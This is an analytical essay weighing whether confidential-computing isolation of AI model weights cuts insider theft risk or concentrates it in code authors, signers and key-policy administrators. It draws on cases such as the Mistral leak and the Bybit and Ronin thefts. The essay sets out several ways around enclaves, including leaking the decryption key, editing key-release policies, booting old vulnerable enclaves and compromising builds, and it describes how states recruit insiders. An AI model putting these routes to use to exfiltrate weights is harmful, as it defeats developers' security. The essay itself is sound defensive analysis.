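# Does hardware isolation of AI model weights reduce insider risk or concentrate it in fewer people?

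## How hardware isolation changes who can obtain the weights

The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who copies them can run the model outside the developer's service, without its usage rules and monitoring. Employees are well placed to make such a copy. Hardware isolation, which vendors sell as confidential computing, runs a model inside processor-protected memory that even the machine's administrators cannot read. This puts the weights beyond the reach of most employees, but not all, because someone still has to write and build the code that runs in the protected memory, and someone has to set the rule for when that code receives the key to decrypt the weights.

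### Why weights are worth stealing

Training a leading AI model costs far more than running it, which makes theft of the weights attractive. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Processing a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a trained model cost less than half a cent, though all these prices are now two years old. Rebuilding a model takes the training data, the algorithmic improvements and thousands of processor-years, whereas a thief needs only enough computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND thought a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

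RAND cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral as evidence of one clear leak of a then-leading model and a second, more arguable one. Neither leak could be undone. RAND's researchers also interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. The experts disagreed about much, especially what the most capable states can do, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

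### What ordinary encryption leaves open

Companies routinely encrypt data on disk and data crossing a network, but neither protects the data while a processor is working on it. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, points out that a customer's prompt then sits in memory in readable form. The weights are readable at that point too. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that running a model means multiplying its weights with its inputs, which the processor can only do with the actual values. Techniques for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are too slow and immature for large models.

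A running model keeps its weights unencrypted in memory. On a conventional server, anyone with full administrative rights can read that memory and therefore has plaintext access (the ability to read the unencrypted weights).

Hardware isolation closes this gap by running code in an enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a protected environment where the weights are readable. The processor blocks everything outside the enclave, including the operating system's kernel, from accessing its memory. It also disables the debugging features that an administrator could otherwise use to watch the program run, and can produce an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware identifying the code the enclave is running. Because large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), the protection has to extend to those chips and their link to the main processor. According to NVIDIA's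 *Confidential AI Solutions*, three generations of the company's GPUs now support this at close to normal speed.

Much of the recent commercial interest has been in hiding customers' data from AI companies. Cohere, a Canadian developer, announced such a service in September 2026, and OpenAI said in November that it was testing one. The same technology can protect developers' weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a specification from the company OPAQUE that keeps weights encrypted until the receiving machine meets conditions the developer has signed. OPAQUE says it has run this process on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, though the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key.

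### An isolated deployment, step by step

The most detailed public description of hardware isolation is a reference architecture that NVIDIA last updated in June 2026. NVIDIA wrote it for developers who ship models to run on customers' machines. The mechanism is the same inside a developer's own data centre, except that the developer's infrastructure staff take the place of the customer's. The sequence below follows NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, with some details from Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

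1. The developer encrypts the finished weights and puts the key in a key management system, a service that holds keys and uses them only for authorised requests. The encrypted files can then sit in ordinary cloud storage. From here on, getting at the weights depends less on knowing the key than on having the system's permission to use it.
2. Engineers write the enclave code, whose job is to load a model and run it. A build system turns the source into an image, the package that the enclave will boot, and staff sign it. They also record its measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the software. A policy administrator enters the approved measurements in the key release policy, the rule saying which attested code may receive the key that decrypts the weights.
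3. A host administrator configures the machine and starts the enclave. The enclave cannot yet read any weights.
4. A separate program, the verifier, sends the enclave a fresh random number. The enclave replies with signed evidence from the main processor and the GPU, including the measurements of the code it booted. The evidence incorporates the random number, so nobody can record a good answer and replay it later.
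5. The verifier checks the evidence against the policy. It rejects unexpected code or firmware, disabled security features and stale evidence.
6. If everything matches, the key management system releases the key. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design it first encrypts the key so that only the enclave that sent the evidence can open it.
7. The enclave decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins to answer requests through a narrow network connection.

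NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* specifies a deliberately minimal image for the confidential virtual machine (CVM), the kind of enclave used here. The image contains only the model server, the attestation software and a few supporting parts, and remote login is disabled. Changing the kernel, a driver or the model server changes the measurements, and the key is not released until someone approves the new measurements. A host administrator therefore cannot secretly swap in a modified version, but the people who approve new versions can.

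Attestation identifies the code but does not establish that it is safe, as two incidents in November 2026 show. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes an attack on NEAR AI, a company that runs models in enclaves to keep customers' prompts private. The attacker exploited a flaw in the company's own proxy, reached an administrative function that had no password, and ran malicious code. The hardware worked as intended throughout, but the software it protected was vulnerable. At another provider, Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Neither case was about stolen weights, and Miller does not attribute either to an insider. But an insider who writes such software could add a vulnerability deliberately.

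### Who could still take the weights

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each party to a deployment controls and what it should never see. The platform operator, who runs the machines, is responsible for launching the enclave correctly and keeping it available, but should have no access to unencrypted weights, keys or the enclave's memory. Neither should anyone with privileged access to the storage, the network or the data centre. The design is meant to stop a host administrator from reading memory or attaching debugging tools, and to stop an attacker from copying readable weights from a disk.

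NVIDIA also lists threats that the protection does not cover. These include a malicious guest image (the software package that boots inside the enclave) supplied by the model provider, "a compromised attestation or key-release administrator", vulnerable code inside the enclave, physical attacks, and side channels (leaks through, for example, timing or memory-access patterns).

In the setting NVIDIA had in mind, a malicious image mainly threatens the customer, since the provider who supplies it already owns the weights. Within a single developer, however, the "model provider" is a group of employees, any one of whom might add something to the image that the company never intended. The controllers are these employees, who write, build or sign enclave code, and the people who administer the key release policy.

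The table applies NVIDIA's division of trust to the staff of one developer. It covers a finished model in service and assumes that each person can act without a colleague's review or approval. Rules such as two-person approval would therefore shrink several entries.

| Role | What this person could do alone before isolation | What this person could do alone after isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Copy the weight files, if the job comes with read access | Send the model requests, but not read its weights |
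| Host administrator | Read the weights from a running server's memory | Copy the encrypted files or shut the service down, but not read the weights with normal administrative tools |
| Data centre technician | Remove a drive holding readable weights, or tamper with a running server | Remove encrypted drives, or attempt a physical attack on the chips |
| Enclave code author | Add code to the model server that leaks the weights | The same, with code that leaks the weights or their key |
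| Build and signing staff | Insert leaking code during the build, leaving the source clean | The same, or sign a malicious image that the policy will accept |
| Policy administrator | Grant themselves use of the decryption key | The same, or approve a malicious image to receive the key |

Isolation takes easy plaintext access away from researchers, host administrators and technicians, but it leaves the controllers' power roughly unchanged, since anyone who writes the software that handles readable weights could always have made it leak them. Controllers therefore go from being a few of the many people who can copy the weights to being most of the people who still can.

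Controllers could also use enclave code to leak the decryption key, which is typically 32 bytes, instead of the weights. A frontier model takes up terabytes, and RAND regards that size as a help to defenders because large transfers are easier to spot or block. Leaking the key avoids that obstacle if the thief has a copy of the encrypted files, which may be stored with much weaker protection.

A policy administrator may be able to steal the weights without any malicious code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at a cloud company. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, works out which key protects them, edits the key policy to allow decryption, and decrypts them. An employee who holds that account legitimately could do the same. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that anyone allowed to edit the key policy can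 technically decrypt the model. They list stolen credentials, a compromised workstation and the recruitment of an insider among the ways an outsider might get that power.

A developer can limit this by generating the key inside an enclave and keeping it there, which RAND's two highest security levels in effect require. An administrator then has no cloud policy to edit. But the release rule becomes part of the enclave's code, so much of the administrator's power passes to the people who write and build that code.

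Build staff are in a similar position, because reviewers usually read source code but the enclave runs the compiled version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target" for this reason. Their preferred check is a reproducible build, in which other parties compile the same source and confirm that the result is identical.

Some of the improvements in the upper half of the table also depend on how much of a model's life isolation covers. NVIDIA's *Scope* page limits the design to inference (running a finished model) and excludes training and fine-tuning. Researchers who train a model on conventional servers may have plaintext access to it until it moves into an enclave, and for longer if nobody destroys the old copies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the readable copies straight after encryption or training the model inside an enclave,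 but they leave the design of enclave training to others. A company that isolates only its public service could leave its whole research staff with the same access as before.

Technicians also have a limited chance of obtaining the weights through physical attacks on confidential computing chips, which Pogorelec notes are real and documented. Someone who extracts a chip's signing key can produce attestations that look valid, and nobody can tell from the signature that the key was stolen. If the policy still accepts an old enclave version with a known flaw, a host administrator can start that version, let it collect the decryption key and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. Preventing it again depends on the controllers, who must promptly remove retired versions from the policy.

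### Total insider risk and the dispute about it

An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, whether by choice, for pay or under threat. Total insider risk is the chance that at least one insider in the organisation enables theft of the weights. One theft is enough to lose control of them, since nobody can recall a stolen copy. An outsider who hijacks a controller's account gains the controller's powers, but this intrusion counts towards the total only if an insider helped.

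Under this definition, the number of people with access can change without changing the total risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 employees can copy the weights and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of enabling a theft in a given year. If they act independently, the total risk is about half a percent. Cutting the group to ten would lower that risk fiftyfold if each person's chance stayed the same. But if each remaining person's chance rose fiftyfold, to 1 in 2,000, the total would still be about half a percent.

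Sabotage and the theft of research ideas are separate harms. An insider can sabotage a model, for example by secretly altering its behaviour, without copying any weights, and an engineer can steal a model's architecture by remembering it.

Isolation limits plaintext access to a small group of controllers, but people disagree about whether this reduces total insider risk. One view is that it does, because most of those who lose access can no longer steal the weights on their own, whether as volunteers, who decide to act unprompted, or as recruits, whom an outsider approaches. A company can also watch a small group far more closely than a large one. The opposing view is that a capable outsider needs only one recruit and will put in whatever effort it takes to get one. Isolation then shortens the list of people worth approaching, and an intelligence service that might have spread bribery, threats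 and patient cultivation over a large workforce can direct them all at a few people it can identify by job title.

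## The case that isolation lowers total insider risk

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that collecting data, training a model and refining it "results in many people with access to the model weights". They first recommend conventional controls, under which staff have access only while their job requires it and a dedicated team monitors who has access and how they use it. Because they accept that insiders can get round some of these controls, they also recommend keeping the weights encrypted during use, mainly by running the model in an enclave. One of their stated aims is to limit the number of people who can reach the weights without anyone else's cooperation.

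Pattern Labs and Anthropic reach a similar design by assuming an attacker who already controls every machine and network resource outside the enclave, whether through hacking or an insider. If the weights stay secret even then, the company no longer has to work out which of its host administrators are honest. For models dangerous enough to need SL4 or SL5, the two highest of RAND's five security levels, they suggest that a developer may want to deny its own staff access to the weights from the start of training.

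Both groups argue by comparing what employees could do before and after isolation, but neither estimates how far insider risk would fall. Their case consists of four claims, some stronger than others.

### Fewer people can copy the weights

An employee who cannot read the weights cannot leak them in anger, sell them or hand them to a blackmailer. This is true whether the employee acts on their own initiative or is recruited by an outsider. Unlike vetting, removing access doesn't require anyone to predict who might turn against the organization.

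Giving fewer people access also makes a leak easier to trace. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that weights can leak even from a select group such as institutional researchers. As more people gain access, the risk can grow and the source becomes harder to identify. An insider who would be one of ten suspects rather than one of five hundred has more reason to hesitate before leaking.

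How far a company can shorten the list of people with access to the weights depends on the tools it can build. Most staff who can read the weights just want to run, test or adjust the model, and access to the files is the easiest way to do that. Shah and colleagues say that developers therefore need interfaces through which engineers can do their normal work without touching the files. Serving a finished model this way is easier than moving training into enclaves, which requires larger changes to the infrastructure and makes it harder for engineers to find and fix faults. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, are also hard to accommodate because they need to see the values that an enclave hides. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention interpretability as a possible use of confidential computing but do not cover its design.

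Hardware also limits isolation. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* surveyed the chips that American laboratories use and found built-in support for confidential computing only in NVIDIA's. Google DeepMind's May 2024 safety framework had listed confidential computing on TPUs, Google's in-house AI chips, as part of its highest security level, at which weights would be "generally not accessible to humans, even non-unilaterally". At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed that TPUs did not yet support it. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA. If a company isolates a model on one kind of chip but also runs it on another without isolation, administrators of the machines without isolation keep their existing access.

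The argument also has smaller weaknesses. People who lose read access can usually still send the model requests, and attackers in research cited by Shah and colleagues used such requests to recover approximate weights or details of the architecture. Shah and colleagues propose detecting and rate-limiting these attempts if the threat proves realistic. Forgotten copies of the weights seem a more ordinary danger. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can defeat the isolation entirely, because anyone who can read a backup doesn't need to attack the enclave.

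None of this overturns the claim, but buying the hardware does not by itself reduce the number of people who can access the weights. A company has to make that reduction and then check it on every machine and for every copy of the weights.

### An ordinary employee's device is no longer a way in

Many thefts start with malware on somebody's laptop. The malware has the same access to the weights as the laptop's owner, so if the owner can only send requests to an enclave, that is all the malware can do.

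A hijacked account counts towards total insider risk only if an insider helped, but that help can be minor. A bribed employee might approve a login prompt, lend a password or plug in a device, and leave the technical work to the people paying. Such help is cheap to buy because the employee needs no skill and can later claim to have been tricked. Isolation makes it much less useful for reaching the weights.

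An attacker may still find research code, internal messages and credentials for other systems on an employee's device. The device may also give access to the encrypted weights, which the attacker could store until a key leaks or the encryption fails. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of these "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks. The attacker can also use the device to reach others. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the workstations on which engineers write enclave code among the targets, because whoever controls one can insert malicious code into the program as the engineer writes it.

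So the attack gets longer, and at some point it has to go through a controller's account or machine, or through a flaw in the enclave itself. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose definition Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, sets a similarly modest goal based on the cost of an attack. Reading an enclave from outside should be "not an economically or logically viable attack during execution".

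### A silent copy becomes a change to signed code

Copying a file is quick and looks like ordinary work. A researcher who loads the weights to steal them may leave the same entry in an access log as one who loads them to run a test.

An insider trying to extract weights from an enclave has to leave more evidence. Code that leaks the weights must be built, signed and allowed by the key release policy before it can receive the key. This leaves a code change attributed to an author, a signed image, a policy edit and a logged key request. The enclave's measurement links these records, so an investigator can establish exactly which version of the software received the key.

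Two features of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design make such a change easier to notice. First, the enclave program is a generic loader that can serve many models, so it "might not require frequent changes". A reviewer who sees a handful of changes a year can study each one, which is hardly possible with a research codebase that hundreds of people edit every day. Second, the program contains no secrets, so the developer can let outsiders audit it or publish the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend doing one or the other.

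They also recommend logging every use of the decryption key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key management system offline until the service needs to decrypt the weights, so an administrator who wanted the key at any other time would first have to bring the system online.

This argument seems to deserve less confidence than the first, because a record of a change doesn't show why someone made it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list ordinary programming errors, such as mistakes in how the enclave reads incoming data, among the ways an attacker could take control of it. An engineer could plant such an error on purpose, and it would look like an accident. Reviewers might miss it, and if they found it, the engineer could apologise and fix it. An administrator who edits the policy to decrypt the weights directly doesn't need to touch the code and leaves perhaps one or two log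 entries. Those entries help only if the administrator cannot delete them and someone else reads them, preferably before the weights are stolen.

The record is probably most effective at deterring volunteers who hope to keep their jobs and stay out of prison. A recruit has less reason to worry about it if they plan to flee the country or if a foreign intelligence service has threatened their family.

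### Vetting and monitoring can go to a few people

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company has five people working on insider threats. If 500 employees have access to the weights, each of the five has to watch a hundred people. If isolation leaves only ten controllers to watch, each has two, and can get to know their work well enough to recognise an odd request, which no one can do for a hundred people.

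Harsher security measures are also more practical with a small group. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting research ideas, lists what defending against the most capable states might involve. Its upper levels include security clearances or an equivalent check, travel restrictions, a duty to report personal relationships, and compulsory holidays, during which a stand-in may notice something irregular. The highest level adds living quarters on site. The specialists consulted for the report mostly agreed that such measures are costly and disagreed about whether the protection is worth the cost. Imposing them on a whole research staff would probably drive many researchers away. Ten well-paid people who knew the terms when they took the job would be more likely to accept them. RAND's security levels for weights also favor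 a small group, since they limit how many people may have access.

This arithmetic overstates the benefit of isolation, though, because the five watchers still have to monitor the other 490 employees, who know most of the company's research secrets. The benefit also depends on the company keeping its security budget. A manager who has just paid for isolation may well conclude that it has solved insider risk and cut the security team.

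### Do controllers gain power they did not have before?

Defenders of isolation argue that it reduces the risk from most insiders, and that the few who can still cause the company to lose its model could already do so before. This is their reply to the standard objection that isolation creates a handful of such people. How far the reply is true depends on the person's job.

The reply is right about the people who write and build the model server, since they could always have made it leak the weights. It is also largely right about cloud administrators. The policy edit that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe requires only encrypted files, a key and permission to change who may use the key. Any company that encrypts its stored files in the cloud has all of these, whether or not it uses enclaves.

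Signing is a less clear case. Many companies already sign software to control what may run on their servers, but on a conventional server a signature does not determine who can read the weights, because the host administrator can read them anyway. Once the key release policy relies on signatures or approved measurements, whoever signs the software or approves the measurements decides which software gets the key. The list of approved measurements is new, so whoever maintains it holds a power that did not previously exist in that form.

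Isolation can also involve people who had nothing to do with the weights before. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer could build its own key management system to remove the risk of someone maliciously editing a policy in a cloud account. Its engineers must then write the code that checks attestations, and an accidental or deliberate error in that code could release the key to an impostor. The developer must also trust hardware vendors and cloud providers to protect the signing keys behind attestation. Forging an attestation is a new way for someone outside the company to help steal its model, although the vendor's employees are not the developer's insiders and a dishonest chip designer could hide a flaw in the hardware even without isolation.

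The defenders' claim therefore holds better for the group than for each person in it. Suppose that of the ten people who can copy the weights after isolation, seven come from the 500 employees who could before and three come from a security team that never had access. Isolation has then taken the ability from 493 people and given it to three. That is still a very large reduction, but those three now pose a risk they did not pose before, and the company should know who they are.

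A company can also strengthen the reply by appointing as signers and policy administrators only people who could already read the weights, so that nobody gains the ability to steal them. The drawback is that infrastructure engineers then approve software their own colleagues wrote, and an independent security team might do that job better.

### Cases in which ordinary access was enough

If insiders mostly steal what their jobs already let them reach, cutting broad access should prevent many thefts. Four well-known cases are relevant, two involving model weights and two involving other secrets.

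In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to outside researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. Isolating Meta's own data centres would not have prevented the leak, because Meta had deliberately sent the files out. Meta could in principle have sent encrypted files that would open only in an enclave on the researcher's machine, but elsiejang1 dates the first GPU with confidential computing to July 2023, so this was not possible in practice at the time. Restricting the files this way would also have defeated much of the purpose of the release, which was to let researchers examine the model and not just talk to it.

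The Mistral leak is a much better example of the kind of theft that isolation prevents. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of one of the company's older models. The customer had the weights on its own systems so that it could run the model, but running a model does not require anyone to read its weights. If the model had run in an enclave under Mistral's key release policy, the employee could have taken only files that were useless elsewhere. That technology was only just becoming available at the time.

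People often cite Linwei Ding's case as a warning to AI companies, although Ding took no weights. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. During that period, Ding was discussing becoming chief technology officer at one Chinese company and was founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning from Google, Ding copied the files to a personal computer.

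A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the other seven, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Amy Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that Ding was sentenced on 1 September to one day short of a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing against the conviction, and the US State Department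 has sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Isolation would not have stopped Ding, who took documents that engineers read for their work. But the case supports the general point about breadth, because a feeble and disorganised theft succeeded for over a year against one of the world's most capable technology companies. Ding uploaded documents for about eleven months, and nobody stopped him in time. A company that overlooks evidence like that may not benefit much from a log of enclave changes either.

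The fourth case is the clearest example of recruitment. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed customer support agents outside the United States to copy customers' data, then demanded $20 million to keep quiet. The agents, who had access to customer records so that they could answer queries, took names, addresses, images of identity documents and account histories of less than 1% of the exchange's monthly users. Isolation would not have prevented this, because an enclave cannot hide records from people whose job is to read them.

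But Coinbase also said that the criminals obtained no passwords or private keys, the secrets that control customers' money. Support agents did not have access to those. The bribes bought only what the agents could see in their jobs, as advocates of isolation would predict. Model weights can be like Coinbase's private keys in that an AI company depends on them, but most of its staff don't need access to them for their daily work.

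Nobody had to corrupt a keyholder in any of the four cases. That is some evidence that wide access is itself a danger. It is weaker evidence that isolation would lower total insider risk, because thieves who find an easy way in have no reason to try a hard one. The cases don't show whether the criminals who bribed support agents would have gone after someone with access to the keys or given up if customer records had been out of reach.

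### Research ideas stay exposed

Much of what makes a leading model valuable is never stored inside an enclave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights exist in code on developers' machines, in documents, in chat messages and in people's memories. RAND's second security level already requires companies to keep weights on servers and off laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a comparable rule for insights would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to carry out.

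The large size of model weights helps defenders protect them, but some of the most important ideas in the field can be conveyed in a short conversation. The RAND team consulted 20 specialists in AI and security around a workshop in May 2025 and catalogued 44 ways to steal insights. Workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat. This includes bribery, extortion, seduction, placing a candidate in the company, and getting researchers to talk. Hardware that protects memory does not prevent any of these when the researcher already knows the secret.

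A current criminal case shows how little computer access such a theft might need. Prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. They argue that the engineer has "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. The engineer pleaded not guilty, Ifeng reported in November 2026. Whatever the court decides, isolating a company's weights would not make a microphone in a meeting room any less effective.

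Isolation helps a little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so hiding the weights removes one of the many ways to learn those methods, but researchers otherwise know as much as they did before.

How much this matters depends on who is stealing. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen training method is useless without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But a thief who has these, or can sell to somebody who does, may benefit for several generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues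 also cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

Isolation would therefore greatly hinder a criminal gang hoping to sell or misuse a finished model. It would hinder a state with its own AI industry less, because the state could ask the same researcher for the training method instead of the weights. Total insider risk, which covers only theft of the weights, could then fall sharply while the state still got much of what it wanted.

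Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy is to divide the knowledge itself, so that few employees know all of it. At their highest level, nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once. They admit that this is particularly hard in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas to make progress.

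## The case that isolation concentrates risk in a few people

Comparing what employees can do before and after isolation leaves out how attackers respond. If isolation stops researchers from copying a model, an intelligence service that wants it will look for one of the few people who still can.

The main argument against isolation as a remedy for insider risk is that it concentrates the risk in the few people who control it. A controller can also do more damage than a researcher who copies a file, because a malicious release, once approved, runs wherever the model runs.

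A critic can conclude from this that each controller faces more pressure than before, which few people would dispute. A stronger claim is that the pressure rises so much that the company is no safer overall. That would require an attacker with enough money, time and skill to win over someone in a small group that the company is watching. The stronger claim therefore depends heavily on how states recruit people and how often anyone has put that much effort into recruiting an insider.

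### How states recruit people

RAND lists human intelligence as one of nine categories of attack on model weights. Security specialists discuss it much less openly than hacking, but RAND says it happens on a large scale.

The obvious way to recruit an insider is to pay them, though the bribe can be disguised. A recruiter might offer an engineer a fee for trying out a new product, or just ask for a favour. Some people will help without payment because they have a grudge or a cause, which the recruiter can encourage. RAND's examples include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade because she opposed US policy in Central America, and the FBI's Robert Hanssen, who said he did it only for money.

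Extortion relies on threats to a person's safety, finances or legal position, or to their relatives. Even a minor criminal can find out where an engineer lives. RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. Recruiters can also create leverage by persuading someone to copy a supposedly unimportant file, then revealing that this was a serious breach and threatening to report it unless the person keeps helping. High pay may make a controller hard to bribe, but it doesn't protect them from extortion.

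A state can also train people before they apply for the job, which RAND calls candidate placement. This costs more than recruiting an existing employee but gives the state more dependable access. Many organisations select candidates on similar criteria, so a state that has already prepared agents for technical careers needs little extra preparation to place one at a particular company.

Pressure can also come through the company. An investor might push for a partnership that gives another institution access, or executives might agree to hand something over. If an executive orders the controllers to approve a release, isolation offers little protection unless the controllers refuse.

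RAND stresses that recruitment is easier and less risky than many people assume, because recruiters can lie about who they are and what they want. An employee who would never help a foreign government may help someone who seems to share their principles. Two of RAND's examples fit AI companies well. A recruiter can claim to want transparency when approaching an employee who thinks the organisation should be more open, or claim to have a plan to slow AI down when approaching one who thinks it is advancing too quickly. If the employee reports the approach, investigators may learn only a false name.

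A policy administrator knows how serious it is to release a decryption key, whatever reason a recruiter posing as a journalist gives for wanting it. The recruiter would probably have to start with a smaller request whose purpose was less clear, and that takes time.

States have shown that they will take the time to get someone inside. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz kept its control systems off the internet, so attackers couldn't hack them remotely. The systems were still infected with Stuxnet, a program that damaged the plant's centrifuges. According to a Yahoo News investigation that RAND cites, the operation involved several front companies set up just to get one mechanic into the plant, as well as attacks on five suppliers. Disconnecting the plant made the few people who could enter it far more valuable to attackers. It also meant that only a handful of governments could carry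 out the attack, so Natanz supports both sides of the argument.

### What a controller is worth to an attacker

According to RAND, recruitment often begins with finding people who have access and are either vulnerable or influential. In a company where hundreds of researchers can read the weights, an outsider may not know exactly who currently has access, but almost any guess would be right. After isolation, most guesses would be wrong, but controllers tend to have recognisable job titles, speak at conferences about confidential computing and describe their work on LinkedIn.

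Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest publishing the enclave program's source code as one defence, but this makes the people who write and approve its code even easier to find. Public code repositories normally record who wrote and who approved each change, which gives an attacker something close to a list of people to target. A company could remove the names before publishing, but then outsiders could not check that the author and the reviewer were different people.

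A malicious release of the enclave code could also reach further than a dishonest host administrator. An administrator on a conventional system can read the weights on the machines they manage, whereas the same enclave code runs on every machine. If the company uses one generic loader for many models, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest, a corrupted version could collect the key to every model the company serves, including new ones, until somebody withdrew approval for that version. This reach matters less to a thief who wants a single model, because all the copies are identical and one is enough, than to a state that wants a continuing supply of new models.

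The barriers that keep host administrators out of an enclave also keep out the company's own security staff. On an ordinary server, security staff can inspect memory, attach a debugger or install software that watches for odd behaviour. An enclave blocks these methods even when the program inside is malicious. They can still monitor the enclave's network traffic, but a 32-byte key sent out that way would be hard to notice.

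Attestation does not help against a bribed approver, since the malicious version is then an approved one. It may even do some harm, because colleagues who see a valid attestation have less reason to look further.

In NVIDIA's scheme a single party, the key-release authority, maintains the approved measurements, enforces the policy and audits the key releases. The scheme assigns responsibilities to organisations, each of which could divide its work among several employees. But if a developer gave the authority's whole role to one administrator, that person would be the most valuable target for bribery and would also control the audit record that might expose it.

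### Three cryptocurrency thefts

There is no public case of anyone recruiting a controller to steal model weights. The nearest parallel is probably cryptocurrency, where a few people's signatures can authorize transfers of hundreds of millions of dollars, and where North Korea, a well-resourced state, has spent years trying to obtain those signatures.

The largest of these thefts cost Bybit, an exchange in Dubai, about $1.5 billion in February 2025, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Bybit required several employees to sign each transfer, but the attackers targeted a developer at Safe, the company whose software the employees used to approve transfers. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* dates the deception of this developer to earlier that month, less than three weeks before the theft. Rokhy (2025), in *Compromised Developer’s Laptop at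 the Center of $1,400,000,000 Bybit Heist*, quotes Safe describing the developer as "one of the very few personnel that had higher access".

With that access the attackers altered Safe's software so that it displayed a routine transfer while the signers approved a different one. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers didn't check the full details on the hardware devices that held their keys. Bybit noticed the loss the same day. Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports that forensic investigators then found the malicious code in a copy saved by a browser. Somebody had removed the original from Safe's systems two minutes after the theft.

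The Bybit case comes close to the failure that critics of isolation worry about. The signatures were genuine, the devices that made them worked, and the blockchain carried out an instruction that the authorized signers had approved. The person whose access mattered most did not work for Bybit. An AI developer that builds its enclave image from other companies' drivers and libraries depends in the same way on people outside the company, who will not be on its list of controllers.

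Three years earlier, attackers had robbed Ronin, a network that handled payments for the video game Axie Infinity. Any withdrawal needed signatures from five of Ronin's nine validators (computers that approve transactions). Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that the game's developer, Sky Mavis, controlled four. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation that supports the game. During a busy period in November 2021, the DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended a month later, but nobody cancelled the permission. Anyone who breached Sky Mavis's systems deeply enough could therefore obtain all five signatures.

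The attackers got into Sky Mavis through a senior engineer. The Block's *How a fake job offer took down the world's most popular crypto*, which relies on two unnamed people with direct knowledge, reports that a fictitious company interviewed the engineer several times and made a very generous offer. The offer document contained spyware. In March 2022 the attackers took cryptocurrency that The Block values at $540 million and Daniel (2022), in *Now we know who's behind one of the largest crypto heists*, values at $615 million. Fortune (2022) reported that Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, after a user tried to withdraw money and couldn't. The US Treasury linked the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean state group.

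Ronin's attackers had to compromise five of nine nominally separate validators, but they could do that by getting into one company. An AI developer could likewise have fewer independent controllers than it appears to if several of them depend on the same administrator or build machine.

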